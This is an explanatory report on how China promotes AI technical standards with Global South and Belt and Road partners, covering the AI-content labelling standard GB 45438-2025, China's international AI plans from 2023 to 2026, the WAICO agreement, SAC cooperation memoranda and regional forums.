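# China's AI standards cooperation with the Global South and Belt and Road partners

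## What is an AI standard, and how does one country's standard come into use in another?

China promotes cooperation on technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI) with other countries, especially in the Global South (the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Oceania). Many of these countries are Belt and Road partners, which means they have signed a cooperation document under the overseas infrastructure and trade programme that China began in 2013. China does part of this work through the three main international standards bodies. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are made up of national standards bodies and committees, while the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are states. China also has its own channels, including its AI plans of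 2023 to 2026, agreements between its standards agency and foreign counterparts, and a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

A government's declared interest in common standards may not lead to a signed agreement, and even a signed agreement may not lead any company or regulator abroad to use a Chinese standard. Telling these situations apart requires some understanding of what a standard is and how one country's standard comes into use in another.

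### Standards, laws and principles

A technical standard is a published document that sets requirements, test methods or guidance for a product, service or process. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a treaty on product rules, adds that a recognised body must have approved the document and that compliance is voluntary. The treaty's term for a document with mandatory compliance is "technical regulation".

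Chinese national standards can be mandatory (code GB), recommended (GB/T) or guidance only (GB/Z), so a GB document counts as a standard in China but as a technical regulation under WTO rules. A document can also change category. According to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), written by a European standards expert posted to China, drafters expect that some GB/Z documents on how AI agents connect to one another may become recommended or even mandatory standards after a pilot phase.

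The labelling of AI-made images shows how principles, laws and standards differ. A statement of principles might say that people should be able to tell when a machine made a picture. The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) make this a legal duty by requiring "conspicuous notification labels" in "appropriate places". The matching standard, GB 45438-2025, defines these requirements in terms that anyone can check. The label must be at an edge or corner of the image, in characters at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side. The law provides the power to act when a label fails this test, and Article 11 of the Measures links the law to the standard by obliging service providers to follow mandatory national standards.

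Conformity assessment is the testing, inspection or certification that shows whether a product or system meets a standard. Checking an image against the 5% rule is a small example.

AI standards can specify more than labels. The *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), issued by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and three other agencies, list definitions of AI terms, metrics for evaluating large models, security requirements for data and algorithms, exchange formats for biometric data, and programming interfaces for AI chips. A country that adopts the definitions commits itself to little, but adopting a chip interface or data format can determine which suppliers' products will work with the ones it already owns.

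### Who makes China's AI standards

The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) issues national standards and represents the country in ISO and IEC. It is part of the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR). Committees draft the standards.

SAC/TC28/SC42 is the committee for AI in general. It mirrors the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI and has its secretariat at the China Electronics Standardization Institute. SESEC reported that by December 2025 the planned national system had grown to 344 AI standards, with 136 national standards and 208 for particular sectors.

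A separate committee, TC260, handles security and drafted the labelling standard. Its next large task is a mandatory standard on the security of AI agents. The Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) allows 18 months for the work. The notice schedules 29 mandatory standards, on subjects from woodworking machines to wheelchairs, and this is the only one for which it also orders an official English version. Few foreign regulators will cite a standard they cannot read, though a translation is still a long way from adoption.

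MIIT also runs its own AI committee for sector standards, MIIT/TC01. SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025* reports that the committee had over 800 member organisations after one year and may compete with SC42. A partner country that asks for "the Chinese standard" on an AI topic may therefore find two candidates.

The 2024 guidelines called for China to write more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026 and to take part in writing at least 20 international ones. Under the heading of "open cooperation", MIIT and its co-issuers encourage Chinese enterprises and public institutions to join international standardization and to draft international standards with firms along the global production chain. This cooperation concerns standards that China writes jointly with others. The guidelines set no target for the adoption of Chinese national standards abroad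 and name no partner country.

China reports far more international standards than the target. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) gives a count as of November 2026 of 29 foundational standards and 49 for applications such as smart cities and manufacturing. The count is broad and comes from the regulator, SAMR. Within the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, SESEC found six published China-led standards and five more in development at the end of 2025.

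### Five routes into another country

A national standard has no force in another country until someone there takes it up. This can happen in five ways, which differ in who decides and in what evidence an outsider could later find.

| Route | Who decides | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption as the other country's own standard | Its national standards body | A national standard with a local number and a notice naming the source |
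| Citation in law or public procurement | Legislature, ministry or regulator; for purchases, the buying agency | The legal text or the tender |
| Clause in a project contract | Client and contractor, sometimes also the lender | The contract and its technical annex, often unpublished |
| Mutual recognition of tests or certificates | Governments, or the bodies that accredit and certify | The agreement, lists of accepted laboratories, certificates |
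| Use in practice, through products bought | No authority; the maker and the buyers | Nothing official; features of the products themselves |

The labelling standard is a good test case because its content is specific. SAMR and SAC issued GB 45438-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology: Labeling Method for Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence*, on 28 February 2025, and it took effect on 1 September 2025. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), from the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes it as the first mandatory national standard on AI.

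Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, which includes a full translation, describes two kinds of label. Users can see or hear explicit labels. On a video, the label must appear in the opening frame and stay for at least two seconds. On audio, a provider may use a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long-short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". Implicit labels are in the metadata, the descriptive data stored inside a file. The provider adds a field named "AIGC", with a value of 1, 2 or 3 for content that is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated, along with codes for the company that made the content and the one that distributed it. A watermark hidden in the content itself is optional.

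If the standards body of a Belt and Road partner wanted to adopt GB 45438-2025 as its own standard, it would first have to choose between taking the text unchanged and modifying it. It could borrow the conventions that ISO/IEC Guide 21-1 (2005) sets out for adopting international standards, which include degrees of correspondence and model adoption notices. Some modification looks hard to avoid, since the only document that GB 45438-2025 incorporates by reference is China's standard for encoding Chinese characters.

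The Bureau of Philippine Standards' *Notice to Relevant Stakeholders* (2024) invited comments on the draft after China had notified the WTO of it under the number G/TBT/N/CHN/1921. The notice is evidence that a foreign agency passed on the draft, which is routine under the treaty, but not that the Philippines adopted it.

Records of formal adoption can also miss a standard's influence. China's standard on AI risk management, GB/T 46347-2025, took guidance from an ISO and IEC document, but SESEC noted that it is neither an adoption nor a modified version of that document. A foreign body could borrow from GB 45438-2025 in the same way, and a search for adoption notices would not find it.

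**Citation.** A communications ministry could instead cite the standard by number in its own rules for online platforms. This too is hypothetical, and its effect would depend largely on whether the citation included a date. Under the convention that GB 45438-2025 itself follows, a dated reference covers only that version, while an undated one covers the latest version, including any amendments. If the ministry left out the date, SAC could change part of that country's law by revising the standard. Such citations are easy to find because governments publish their laws, and a draft may also appear in a WTO notice, as China's did.

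Public procurement is harder to follow because Article 1.4 of the WTO's *TBT Agreement* exempts specifications that government bodies write for their own purchases. If a state broadcaster asked bidders for video software that labels its output according to GB 45438-2025, the tender might be the only record.

A standard can also come into use through a **contract**. For example, a city might hire a Chinese company to build a public information service with AI-generated video, under a contract whose technical annex lists GB 45438-2025 among the applicable standards. The clause binds the two parties for that project without any decision by a regulator or parliament, and other suppliers in the country can ignore it. Such contracts often stay confidential, so the lack of published examples is weak evidence either way.

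**Mutual recognition.** In a mutual recognition agreement, each side accepts the other's standards, test results or certificates. If a country accepts Chinese laboratories' reports of tests against its own rules, exporters avoid a second test, but no Chinese standard comes into use there. That happens only if the country accepts compliance with a Chinese standard, such as GB 45438-2025, as sufficient for its market. If a country did accept GB 45438-2025 in this way, a laboratory could readily certify that an image generator writes labels of the right size and fills in the right metadata fields. It could certify little about how well platforms detect unlabelled content because, as OCPL points out, the standard sets numerical requirements for labelling but none for detection accuracy.

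The last route, **use in practice**, needs no decision by any public body. A Chinese company might ship the same software everywhere, so that files made in Nairobi or Jakarta would carry the "AIGC" field because files made in Shanghai do. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted guidelines on identification methods for AI-generated synthetic image content* describes a follow-up guide under which the field in image files carries TC260's own identifier. An investigator could look for that identifier, although a screenshot of the image would not contain it.

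Some evidence on labelling points the other way. Seedance 2.0, the video generator that ByteDance offers overseas, does not have to comply with China's labelling rules, and OCPL found that it produces video without a visible watermark by default. That finding does not establish whether the files carry hidden metadata. Foreign companies have little reason to adopt China's labelling format themselves. ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* observes that only Chinese AI companies must write metadata compatible with the Chinese system. OpenAI and Google have committed to a rival format, C2PA. A company can switch off a label for export. Standards are more likely to spread through use in practice when they are built deep into a product, such as the interface between a chip and the software that runs on it, because a separate export version would be expensive.

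### Why a country would work outside ISO and IEC

All five routes need only one willing partner or customer. A standard that goes through ISO or IEC needs the agreement of many national bodies, and reaching that agreement takes time and changes the text. According to the WTO treaty, the standards of the international community are based on consensus.

China's work on the risks of generative AI shows both effects. Chinese experts lead the drafting of an ISO and IEC specification, and some of them, from Alibaba Cloud, are also preparing a Chinese national standard based on its framework. At the December 2025 meeting that SESEC attended, they said the specification's technical content was unlikely to be directly applicable in China and that they would change it substantially. Many of their colleagues wanted to publish the national standard before the international specification was final, partly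 to give domestic industry a first-mover advantage. A country that leads an international project but still wants its own version sooner might also offer that version directly to partners.

Trade law is another reason to act early in international standardisation. Under the treaty's code of good practice, standards bodies that accept the code must base their standards on international ones that exist or are nearly complete, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. This makes it harder for a national standard to gain adoption abroad once ISO and IEC have set a competing one. Developing countries have more freedom because, under Article 12.4, they should not be expected to use international standards that do not suit their development, financial and trade needs. A partner in the Global South that preferred a Chinese standard could cite that article, at least for products. The treaty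 does not cover services, and much AI is sold as a service.

A standard that two governments agree between themselves outside ISO and IEC, or that a regional group adopts, does not get the preference that the code gives to international standards. Under the treaty, a body counts as international only if it is open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members. The standard's sponsor also has to persuade each additional country separately.

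## What do China's international AI plans say about standards?

China published four main plans on AI for an international audience between October 2023 and July 2026, and all four mention standards. These plans are public offers to partner countries, so any attempt to persuade those countries to use Chinese standards may well appear in them. In July 2026, China also founded WAICO with 28 other countries.

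The plans are proposals, and no other country has to act on them. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the plans issued up to September 2025 under "Positions" on its page *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, beside papers on military AI and ethics. WAICO has a firmer legal basis because it rests on a treaty that states sign and then ratify.

### The 2023 initiative

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing in October 2023. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023) uses the word "standards" once, in a call for all countries to develop "norms and standards based on broad consensus". It does not specify who should write them or what they should cover.

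Later in the initiative, China proposes "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels". Under such a system, a regulator would sort AI products by the harm they could do and require stricter tests for the riskier ones. A music recommender might need no test, while software that reads medical scans might need a report from an independent laboratory. Two countries could rely on each other's reports only if they sorted products in a similar way and measured the same things, and standards would specify how to do both. The initiative leaves open whether there would be one system for the world or a separate one for each country.

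Two other passages are in tension with any wish to spread Chinese rules. Under the first, countries that supply AI products and services abroad should "strictly abide by" the laws of the countries they supply. Under the second, governance should proceed "with full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". A Chinese company selling in Indonesia should therefore follow Indonesian requirements, though Indonesia's government could still choose to write a Chinese standard into them.

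### The UN resolution and the 2024 plan

In 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution on AI capacity-building that China had initiated, according to the World Internet Conference (2026), an international organisation based in Beijing. Capacity-building means giving a country the skills, equipment and institutions to use and regulate AI for itself. The resolution, A/RES/78/311, has wider backing than any of China's own plans, though General Assembly resolutions of this kind only make recommendations.

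That September, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its plan for carrying out the resolution, the *AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All* (2024). The plan separates goals from what China itself offers to do, and it puts standards under the goals. China supports "global, interoperable AI risk assessment frameworks, standards and governance system" under the UN, which should take developing countries' interests into account. This is a weaker aim than a single world standard, because interoperable frameworks can differ between countries as long as results from one make sense in another. China mentions neither ISO nor IEC here, and gives its own standards agency no role.

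One of China's offers in the plan is to "actively share policies and technical practices in AI testing, evaluation, certification, and regulation". This could bring Chinese methods to foreign regulators sooner than working toward UN standards could. Officials who learn from Chinese instructors how to test a chatbot will probably learn the tests used in China. Their ministries would still decide whether to adopt those tests, and China does not ask them to in the plan.

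In the plan, the Chinese government also promised to hold 10 AI workshops and seminars by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries, building on a first workshop in 2024. The World Internet Conference reported in 2026 that China had hosted "several" workshops on AI development, governance and application. The report does not confirm that China held all 10 or that the workshops taught standards, although a session on governance could well have included them.

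### The 2025 action plan

Premier Li Qiang announced the Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. The conference published the plan's 13 points without a list of signatories. Five of the points deal with standards or the mutual recognition of tests, far more than in either earlier plan.

Point 8 of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is the most general on standards. In it, China supports "more dialogue among standard-setting bodies of states" and the role of international organisations, naming ITU, ISO and IEC. China also wants industry to help speed up the writing and revision of standards on security, industry and ethics. The sentence on dialogue gives political backing to direct talks between SAC and its foreign counterparts. Point 8 allows agencies to use such talks to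 prepare a common position for an ISO vote or to reach an agreement of their own.

Point 4 is shorter but could matter more commercially. China wants to "promote the establishment of a unified computing power standard system". Computing power here means the capacity of chips and data centres to run AI. If the system covered only units of measurement, a buyer in Senegal could compare offers from two data centres more easily, and no supplier would gain much advantage. If it also covered the programming interfaces of AI chips, it could favour some suppliers over others. China doesn't specify what the system would cover or who would write it, but "unified" is a stronger word than "interoperable", which China uses for infrastructure in the same point.

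In point 7, China proposes to "jointly establish AI energy and water efficiency standards", which might set out how to measure the electricity and cooling water a data centre uses. Point 10, on safety, includes calls to improve standards for data security and personal information and to "implement secure development standards", meaning rules for building software safely from the start. China does not say whose standards it means, so each government could take the passage to refer to its own.

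The last relevant provision is in point 12, on capacity-building, where China encourages the leading AI countries to help developing ones by, among other things, "building mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". Suppose a Chinese company wants to sell a health chatbot in Kenya. A laboratory in Shanghai tests it for dangerous medical advice and puts the report on the platform, and the Kenyan regulator accepts the report without repeating the test. Someone must first decide which questions to ask the chatbot and how many bad answers to allow. The plan does not specify whether the two countries would use a Chinese standard, take the test from ISO, or write it together.

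The American National Standards Institute, which coordinates standards work in the United States, highlighted much the same provisions. Its *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) lists the dialogue between standards bodies, the computing power system and the efficiency standards as key elements. It omits the mutual recognition platforms, even though they could bring a Chinese standard into use without formal adoption.

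An AI+ International Cooperation Initiative followed on 24 September 2025, and the foreign ministry includes it in its list of positions. "AI Plus" is a Chinese policy term for applying AI in existing sectors such as manufacturing, health care and farming. China had already used the term in its 2024 and July 2025 plans.

### The 2026 action plan

A different part of the government, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), led the next plan. The NDRC, China's economic planning agency, issued the AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan with other departments on 17 July 2026. One of the plan's eight initiatives concerns rules and standards, and English accounts translate that initiative's title differently. Lexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) has "joint development of rules and standards". Xinhua, the official news agency, has "coordinated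 development" in *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) and "advancing the development" in *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026).

The wording matters because partners help draft standards that are developed jointly, while a government can advance standards by itself. None of the three accounts lists the measures under the heading, so it is unclear from them which subjects the NDRC intends to cover or which body would do the work.

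Lexis China adds that China will promote the "standardized application" of AI agents. The phrase may mean orderly use more than compliance with a technical standard. But once SAC's planned mandatory standard on agent security is available in English, China will have a text to show partners.

China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that the plan also encourages countries to jointly build international open-source AI communities. Programmers who build on shared code adopt its data formats and interfaces, whether or not a standards body has approved them. These communities could therefore spread Chinese technical conventions without a Chinese standard, but they could equally spread foreign conventions that Chinese developers already use.

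A companion plan on AI ethics came out on the same day under the guidance of MIIT and others. The plan calls on countries to develop governance approaches suited to their national conditions, according to CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance*. This suggests that, at least on ethics, the Chinese government doesn't want every partner to follow one set of rules.

### WAICO

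China proposed WAICO at the 2025 conference and hosted the signing of its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, a day before the NDRC's plan appeared. The plan does not name WAICO, but Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) describes it as WAICO's "to-do list".

Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement establishing WAICO for China. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its stated aim is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

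**Membership.** Representatives of 29 countries signed on the first day, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatories, Dominica on 30 July and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on 31 July. The list of 37 in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* has 16 countries in Asia, including Russia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. It includes Brazil and South Africa, but not India or any member of the European Union or the G7.

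By November the number had risen to 38, according to foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who called them all founding members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (曹 and 孙, Xinhua, 2026).

A government signs the agreement to show that it intends to join, and later ratifies or accepts it to be bound by it. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026. Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) gives the full text of the legislature's decision, a single sentence with no reservations. The spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify. *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (Казаков, 2026) reported that Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify China.

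WAICO is not yet fully operational. SESEC reported in August that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance. On 9 November, Guo still referred to a preparatory process and said China would work to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South.

Accounts of the agreement differ on whether standards are part of WAICO's work. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), gives WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems interoperable and supporting open-source software. The RCC brings together the communications authorities of post-Soviet countries, and six of the agreement's first 29 signatories belong to it. SESEC's summary instead gives the priorities as capacity-building, matching AI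 supply with demand, and support for the UN. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the signing does not mention standards either.

These accounts are compatible if standards are one of several functions and not a priority. "Harmonising" can also mean anything from comparing lists of national standards to agreeing on identical texts. The RCC's report is therefore reasonable evidence that WAICO may discuss technical standards, but not that it can impose them.

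The structure SESEC describes would allow such discussions. A Council takes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. It can also create subsidiary bodies and working groups, so it could easily set up a working group on standards. But neither SESEC nor the RCC mentions a power to issue standards that members must adopt. Each country would still have to adopt any text agreed in a working group through one of the usual routes, such as its national standards body.

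It is also doubtful whether a WAICO standard would count as international under the WTO treaty's test of openness to all WTO members. SESEC reports that any state can join WAICO, which largely meets that test. But some WTO members, including the European Union, Hong Kong and Taiwan, are not UN member states, so openness to every state might not be enough.

WAICO may do more to spread Chinese standards by matching supply with demand than through any working group. If it introduced a Zambian ministry to a Chinese supplier, they could sign a contract that cites Chinese standards, or the ministry could buy a product built to them. Neither would require the Council to make a decision about standards.

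### What changed between 2023 and 2026

| Text | Issuer | Provisions on standards | Bodies named for the work | Binding on other countries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | China | Standards by "broad consensus"; tests by risk level | None | No |
| AI Capacity-Building Action Plan, September 2024 | China | Interoperable risk-assessment standards; sharing of practice in testing and certification | UN | No |
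| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | China, through the World AI Conference | Computing power, energy and water, data security, secure development; mutual recognition of safety assessments | National standards bodies, ITU, ISO, IEC | No |
| AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan, July 2026 | NDRC and other departments | Development of rules and standards, as one of eight initiatives | None in the published summaries | No |
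| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | Signatory states | Harmonising technical standards, according to the RCC | WAICO | Yes, for states that join, once in force; no reported duty to adopt standards |

Over these three years, China moved from a general phrase to specific subjects, some of which, like computing power, have large commercial stakes. Its preferred setting also changed. In 2023 China supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI. The institution it later founded, WAICO, is independent of the UN, has its seat in Shanghai and began with members that China had gathered. UN Secretary-General António Guterres nevertheless called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In its 2025 plan, China still calls the UN "the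 main channel" for helping developing countries bridge the digital divide.

In its plans of 2023, 2024 and July 2025, China does not ask partners to adopt Chinese national standards. The plans contain no GB numbers or references to SAC. Where China describes how countries should set standards, it refers to consensus, dialogue and joint work. The summaries of the 2026 plan by Xinhua, Lexis China and China Daily do not mention Chinese national standards either, but this is weaker evidence because summaries of a few paragraphs would probably omit such a detail.

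China may still ask partners to use particular Chinese standards, even though these plans contain no such request. A request like that is unlikely to appear in a plan for a worldwide audience, because it would invite the charge that China wants to write everyone's rules. It would fit more naturally in an agreement between SAC and a single partner's standards agency.

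## What has China's standards agency agreed with partner countries?

SAC has signed standardization documents with dozens of Belt and Road partners. Many are memoranda of understanding, in which two agencies record what they intend to do together. These memoranda usually create no legal duties, and the work that follows may have little to do with adopting Chinese standards.

### What a cooperation document contains

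China's SAMR and Cambodia's industry ministry signed three memoranda in the spring of 2025. SESEC lists one on standardization, one on metrology (the science of measurement) and one on conformity assessment. Their stated aim is to deepen cooperation through technical collaboration and capacity building.

The follow-up was mostly about measuring instruments. *Cambodia, China Advance Cooperation in Metrology, Quality Infrastructure*, from Cambodia's state news agency AKP, reports that the two ministers met in Beijing on 17 November and concentrated on upgrading Cambodia's testing equipment, improving calibration and training metrology experts. China's National Institute of Metrology also gave Cambodia three pieces of equipment, according to Cambodia Investment Review. Better instruments let a Cambodian laboratory test a kettle against any country's standard. The ministers also discussed standardization,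 but neither account mentions a Chinese standard that Cambodia agreed to adopt.

Other documents have similar contents. In April 2025, SAMR signed three with Uzbekistan's technical regulation agency. The two countries' accreditation bodies, which check that laboratories and certifiers are competent, signed a separate memorandum on information and staff exchanges, training seminars and joint research. SESEC's *China and South Africa Signed MOUs for Quality Infrastructure* (2026) describes a similar agreement with South Africa's accreditation body, signed in June 2026, that also covers joint assessments. The two sides had initialled the text almost two years earlier, in September 2024.

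Some partners go further and compare their standards with China's. SESEC's *SAC Report on Standardization Achievements of the 10th Anniversary* (2025), a translation of SAC's ten-year report on the Belt and Road, describes how China and Russia exchanged, translated and compared their aircraft standards for a planned wide-body airliner. They then signed a catalogue of 252 standards for mutual recognition.

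Most of the documents that SAC and SESEC describe commit partners to much less than such a catalogue would. A partner can attend every seminar, receive every translation and still adopt an ISO standard or keep its own. SAC gives little more than the titles of its documents with Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan. The Saudi document was an action plan for 2019 to 2021 under a technical cooperation agreement, so it has expired unless the two sides renewed it.

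### How many agreements there are

The network grew at successive Belt and Road forums, which Chinese leaders host for partner governments. At the first, in 2017, China and authorities in 12 countries signed a joint initiative on standards cooperation. The 12 included Cambodia, Ethiopia, Kazakhstan and Russia, but also Greece and Switzerland. The Saudi action plan followed at the second forum in 2019. At the third, in 2023, SAC signed memoranda with Kazakhstan's standards institute and with the African Electrotechnical Standardization Commission. The African memorandum linked SAC to a whole region, though only for electrical technology.

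SESEC's *Major Outcomes of China’s International Standardization During 14th Five-Year Plan* (2025), which summarises an SAC briefing of November 2025, gives the most recent total. SESEC's *China Reports Major Progress in Quality Certification International Cooperation* (2026) gives a separate total for certification. The figures are easy to confuse, partly because 65 occurs in two of them with different meanings.

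| Count | Published | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 54 documents with 43 countries | January 2025 | SAC's agreements with Belt and Road partners |
| 108 documents with 65 organisations | January 2025 | The 54 above, plus agreements with other countries' standards bodies and with regional and international bodies |
| 65 documents with 48 countries | November 2025 | Standardization agreements with Belt and Road partners, apparently an update of the 54 |
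| 42 of 138 intergovernmental agreements | January and November 2025 | Wider agreements between governments that include standards cooperation |
| 159 documents with over 40 countries and regions | June 2026 | SAMR's bilateral agreements on certification |

The 65 documents are almost certainly a running total, although the briefing covered only 2021 to 2025. SAC had already counted 54 in its ten-year report, one of the outcomes of the 2023 forum. The figure of 42 out of 138 is the same in both publications, which suggests that SAC reused it. None of the totals separates active from expired agreements. The South African memoranda came too late to be included in the November count.

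### Translation, a database and training

Cheng (2025) reported in *China deepens standards cooperation* that China had published 2,484 foreign-language editions of its national standards by July 2025, including 146 new ones in 11 languages. The ten-year report gave a total of just over 1,700, plus more than 1,000 translated industry standards.

SAC also launched a Belt and Road standards database in 2019. It has general information on 149 countries, including China, and 1.32 million searchable bibliographic entries covering 59 countries and six international or regional organisations. The entries identify standards but do not include their text, so users still have to obtain copies.

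The training figures are less consistent. In the preface to the ten-year report, SAC counts exchanges with 1,520 officials and experts from 102 countries, but later in the report it counts 421 from 50 countries, at 16 workshops. The larger figure probably includes other kinds of meeting. For 2021 to 2025, GMT8 Press' *During the period of the fourteenth Five-Year Plan* (2026) gives 51 sessions and 1,982 foreign experts from more than 100 countries. The subjects listed include electric vehicles, bridges, green energy and the digital economy. AI is not listed, though it may have come up under the digital economy.

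### Chinese standards in use abroad, outside AI

Chinese standards have come into use abroad in other fields, by all five of the routes described earlier.

**Digital television.** Laos and Cambodia broadcast dozens of programmes to more than 100,000 users in DTMB, China's standard for digital television sent from ground transmitters. MIIT promoted this through a demonstration project with both countries. They probably adopted DTMB first through a project contract and then through use, because once a transmitter sends DTMB signals, every viewer needs a receiver that can decode them. SAC does not report whether either country also made DTMB a national standard.

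SAC reports that countries including Vietnam, Russia and Pakistan formally adopted nine Chinese standards for household appliances such as rice cookers, kettles and washing machines. SESEC translates the verb as "adapted", but the Chinese original, the Standardization Administration of China's *“一带一路”10周年标准化成果报告*, uses 转化, the usual term for converting an outside standard into a national one. SAC gives no local standard numbers, so readers cannot easily check which country adopted which standard.

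Chinese **railway** standards reached partner countries through project contracts. On Indonesia's Jakarta–Bandung high-speed line, they cover the track gauge, tunnel cross-sections, signalling and carriage interfaces, with some local changes. SAC's wording on railways has become stronger. In its ten-year report, SAC said it had shared Chinese railway practice and supported eight foreign projects. In its November 2025 summary, it said the eight projects had "adopted" Chinese standards. One of them, the China–Kyrgyzstan–Uzbekistan railway, was among the links that SAC was still pursuing when it wrote the earlier report.

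Mutual recognition has worked for cast-iron pipe fittings, a much simpler product. China has an arrangement with 44 Belt and Road countries covering its standard for them, GB/T 3287, and SESEC reports that exports to those countries became more efficient. China and Laos have also made a Chinese customs standard the technical specification for zones free of foot-and-mouth disease. This is close to citing the standard in law, because it sets the terms on which animals may cross the border.

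SAC doesn't trace the television, appliance or railway cases to any of its memoranda. Chinese builders and equipment makers brought Chinese standards to the railways and probably to the television networks. The number of memoranda is therefore a poor guide to how many Chinese standards are in use, and this is probably true for AI too.

### How much of this concerns AI?

Very little of the published cooperation concerns AI. SAC's ten-year report, its 2021–25 summary and the accounts of its recent agreements list no bilateral memorandum specifically on AI standards. A search that also covered translated standards, regional bodies and the Shanghai AI conferences found one bilateral arrangement for AI standards, a working group with Cambodia. It found no partner that had adopted or recognised a Chinese AI standard. SAC names only some of its agreements, so the others could include unreported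 AI clauses.

The ten-year report does not contain the Chinese term for artificial intelligence, 人工智能. This may be partly because most of the decade it covers came before the boom in generative AI. The report does describe a statement on smart cities in which the leaders of China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) promote the exchange and mutual recognition of standards for smart-city technology. Smart cities may well use AI to control traffic or monitor cameras, but SAC's description of the statement does not mention AI. The closest the report comes to AI is SAC's translation software, which uses neural networks to translate Chinese standards into English.

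The November 2025 summary does mention AI, but as an example of China's work on international standards. South Africa's trade minister, Parks Tau, listed "artificial intelligence metrology" among the opportunities that the 2026 memoranda might open. This presumably means agreed ways to measure how well an AI system performs. China and South Africa have not announced any such project.

Translated AI standards are also scarce. China had nearly 200 key AI standards by August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). The clearest example in English is a set of standards on how AI agents connect to one another, which the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) and partners released in Chinese and English in July 2026. It appears to be the eight-part series GB/Z 185-2026. According to Ma (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, the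 series covers how agents identify themselves, find one another, exchange messages and call on software tools. Interfaces of this kind can spread with a product, but the series is only guidance in China.

### Regional bodies

**ASEAN.** The most specific AI commitments came from a forum in Nanning, in southern China, on 27 August 2025. Its theme was AI, whereas the 2019, 2021 and 2023 forums had dealt with standards in general. SESEC's *China-ASEAN Standardization Forum Yields Fruitful Outcomes in AI* (2025) reports 19 outcomes, including the China–Cambodia AI Standardization Working Group, an initiative on standards for sustainable AI development and another on AI in health care. Five agreements with technical institutions in Vietnam, Laos, Myanmar and Cambodia covered metrology and inspection rather than AI.

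The Guangxi regional government's larger goal is a system for mutual recognition of AI standards with ASEAN. Its report, carried by China Daily as *China, ASEAN explore new path for AI standardization* (2025), describes efforts to set one up. Cambodia and Myanmar seem receptive. *Secretary of State Sok Puthyvuth led a delegation* (2025), from Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications, gives "the consistency of AI standards" as one purpose of the forum. Myanmar's deputy science minister said there that AI standardization could meet ASEAN's technology needs, according to Myanmar Digital News (2025).

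SESEC warns foreign companies that regional rules centred on Chinese technical standards are "taking shape" in AI and electric vehicles. The outcomes it lists only weakly support this claim for AI. The Cambodian working group could be a step towards adopting Chinese standards, but SESEC names no Chinese AI standard that the group would consider.

The **Shanghai Cooperation Organisation** (SCO) is a political and security group whose members include China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Iran and several Central Asian states. Its members' standards agencies launched a cooperation mechanism in Qingdao on 8 July 2025, initiated by SAMR and its Russian counterpart. SESEC reported that the plan included technical working groups, with AI first on the list of subjects. Xinhua's *SCO establishes first standardization cooperation mechanism at Qingdao conference* (2025) is more cautious, stating that the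 conference was "expected to encourage" members to cooperate on AI standards.

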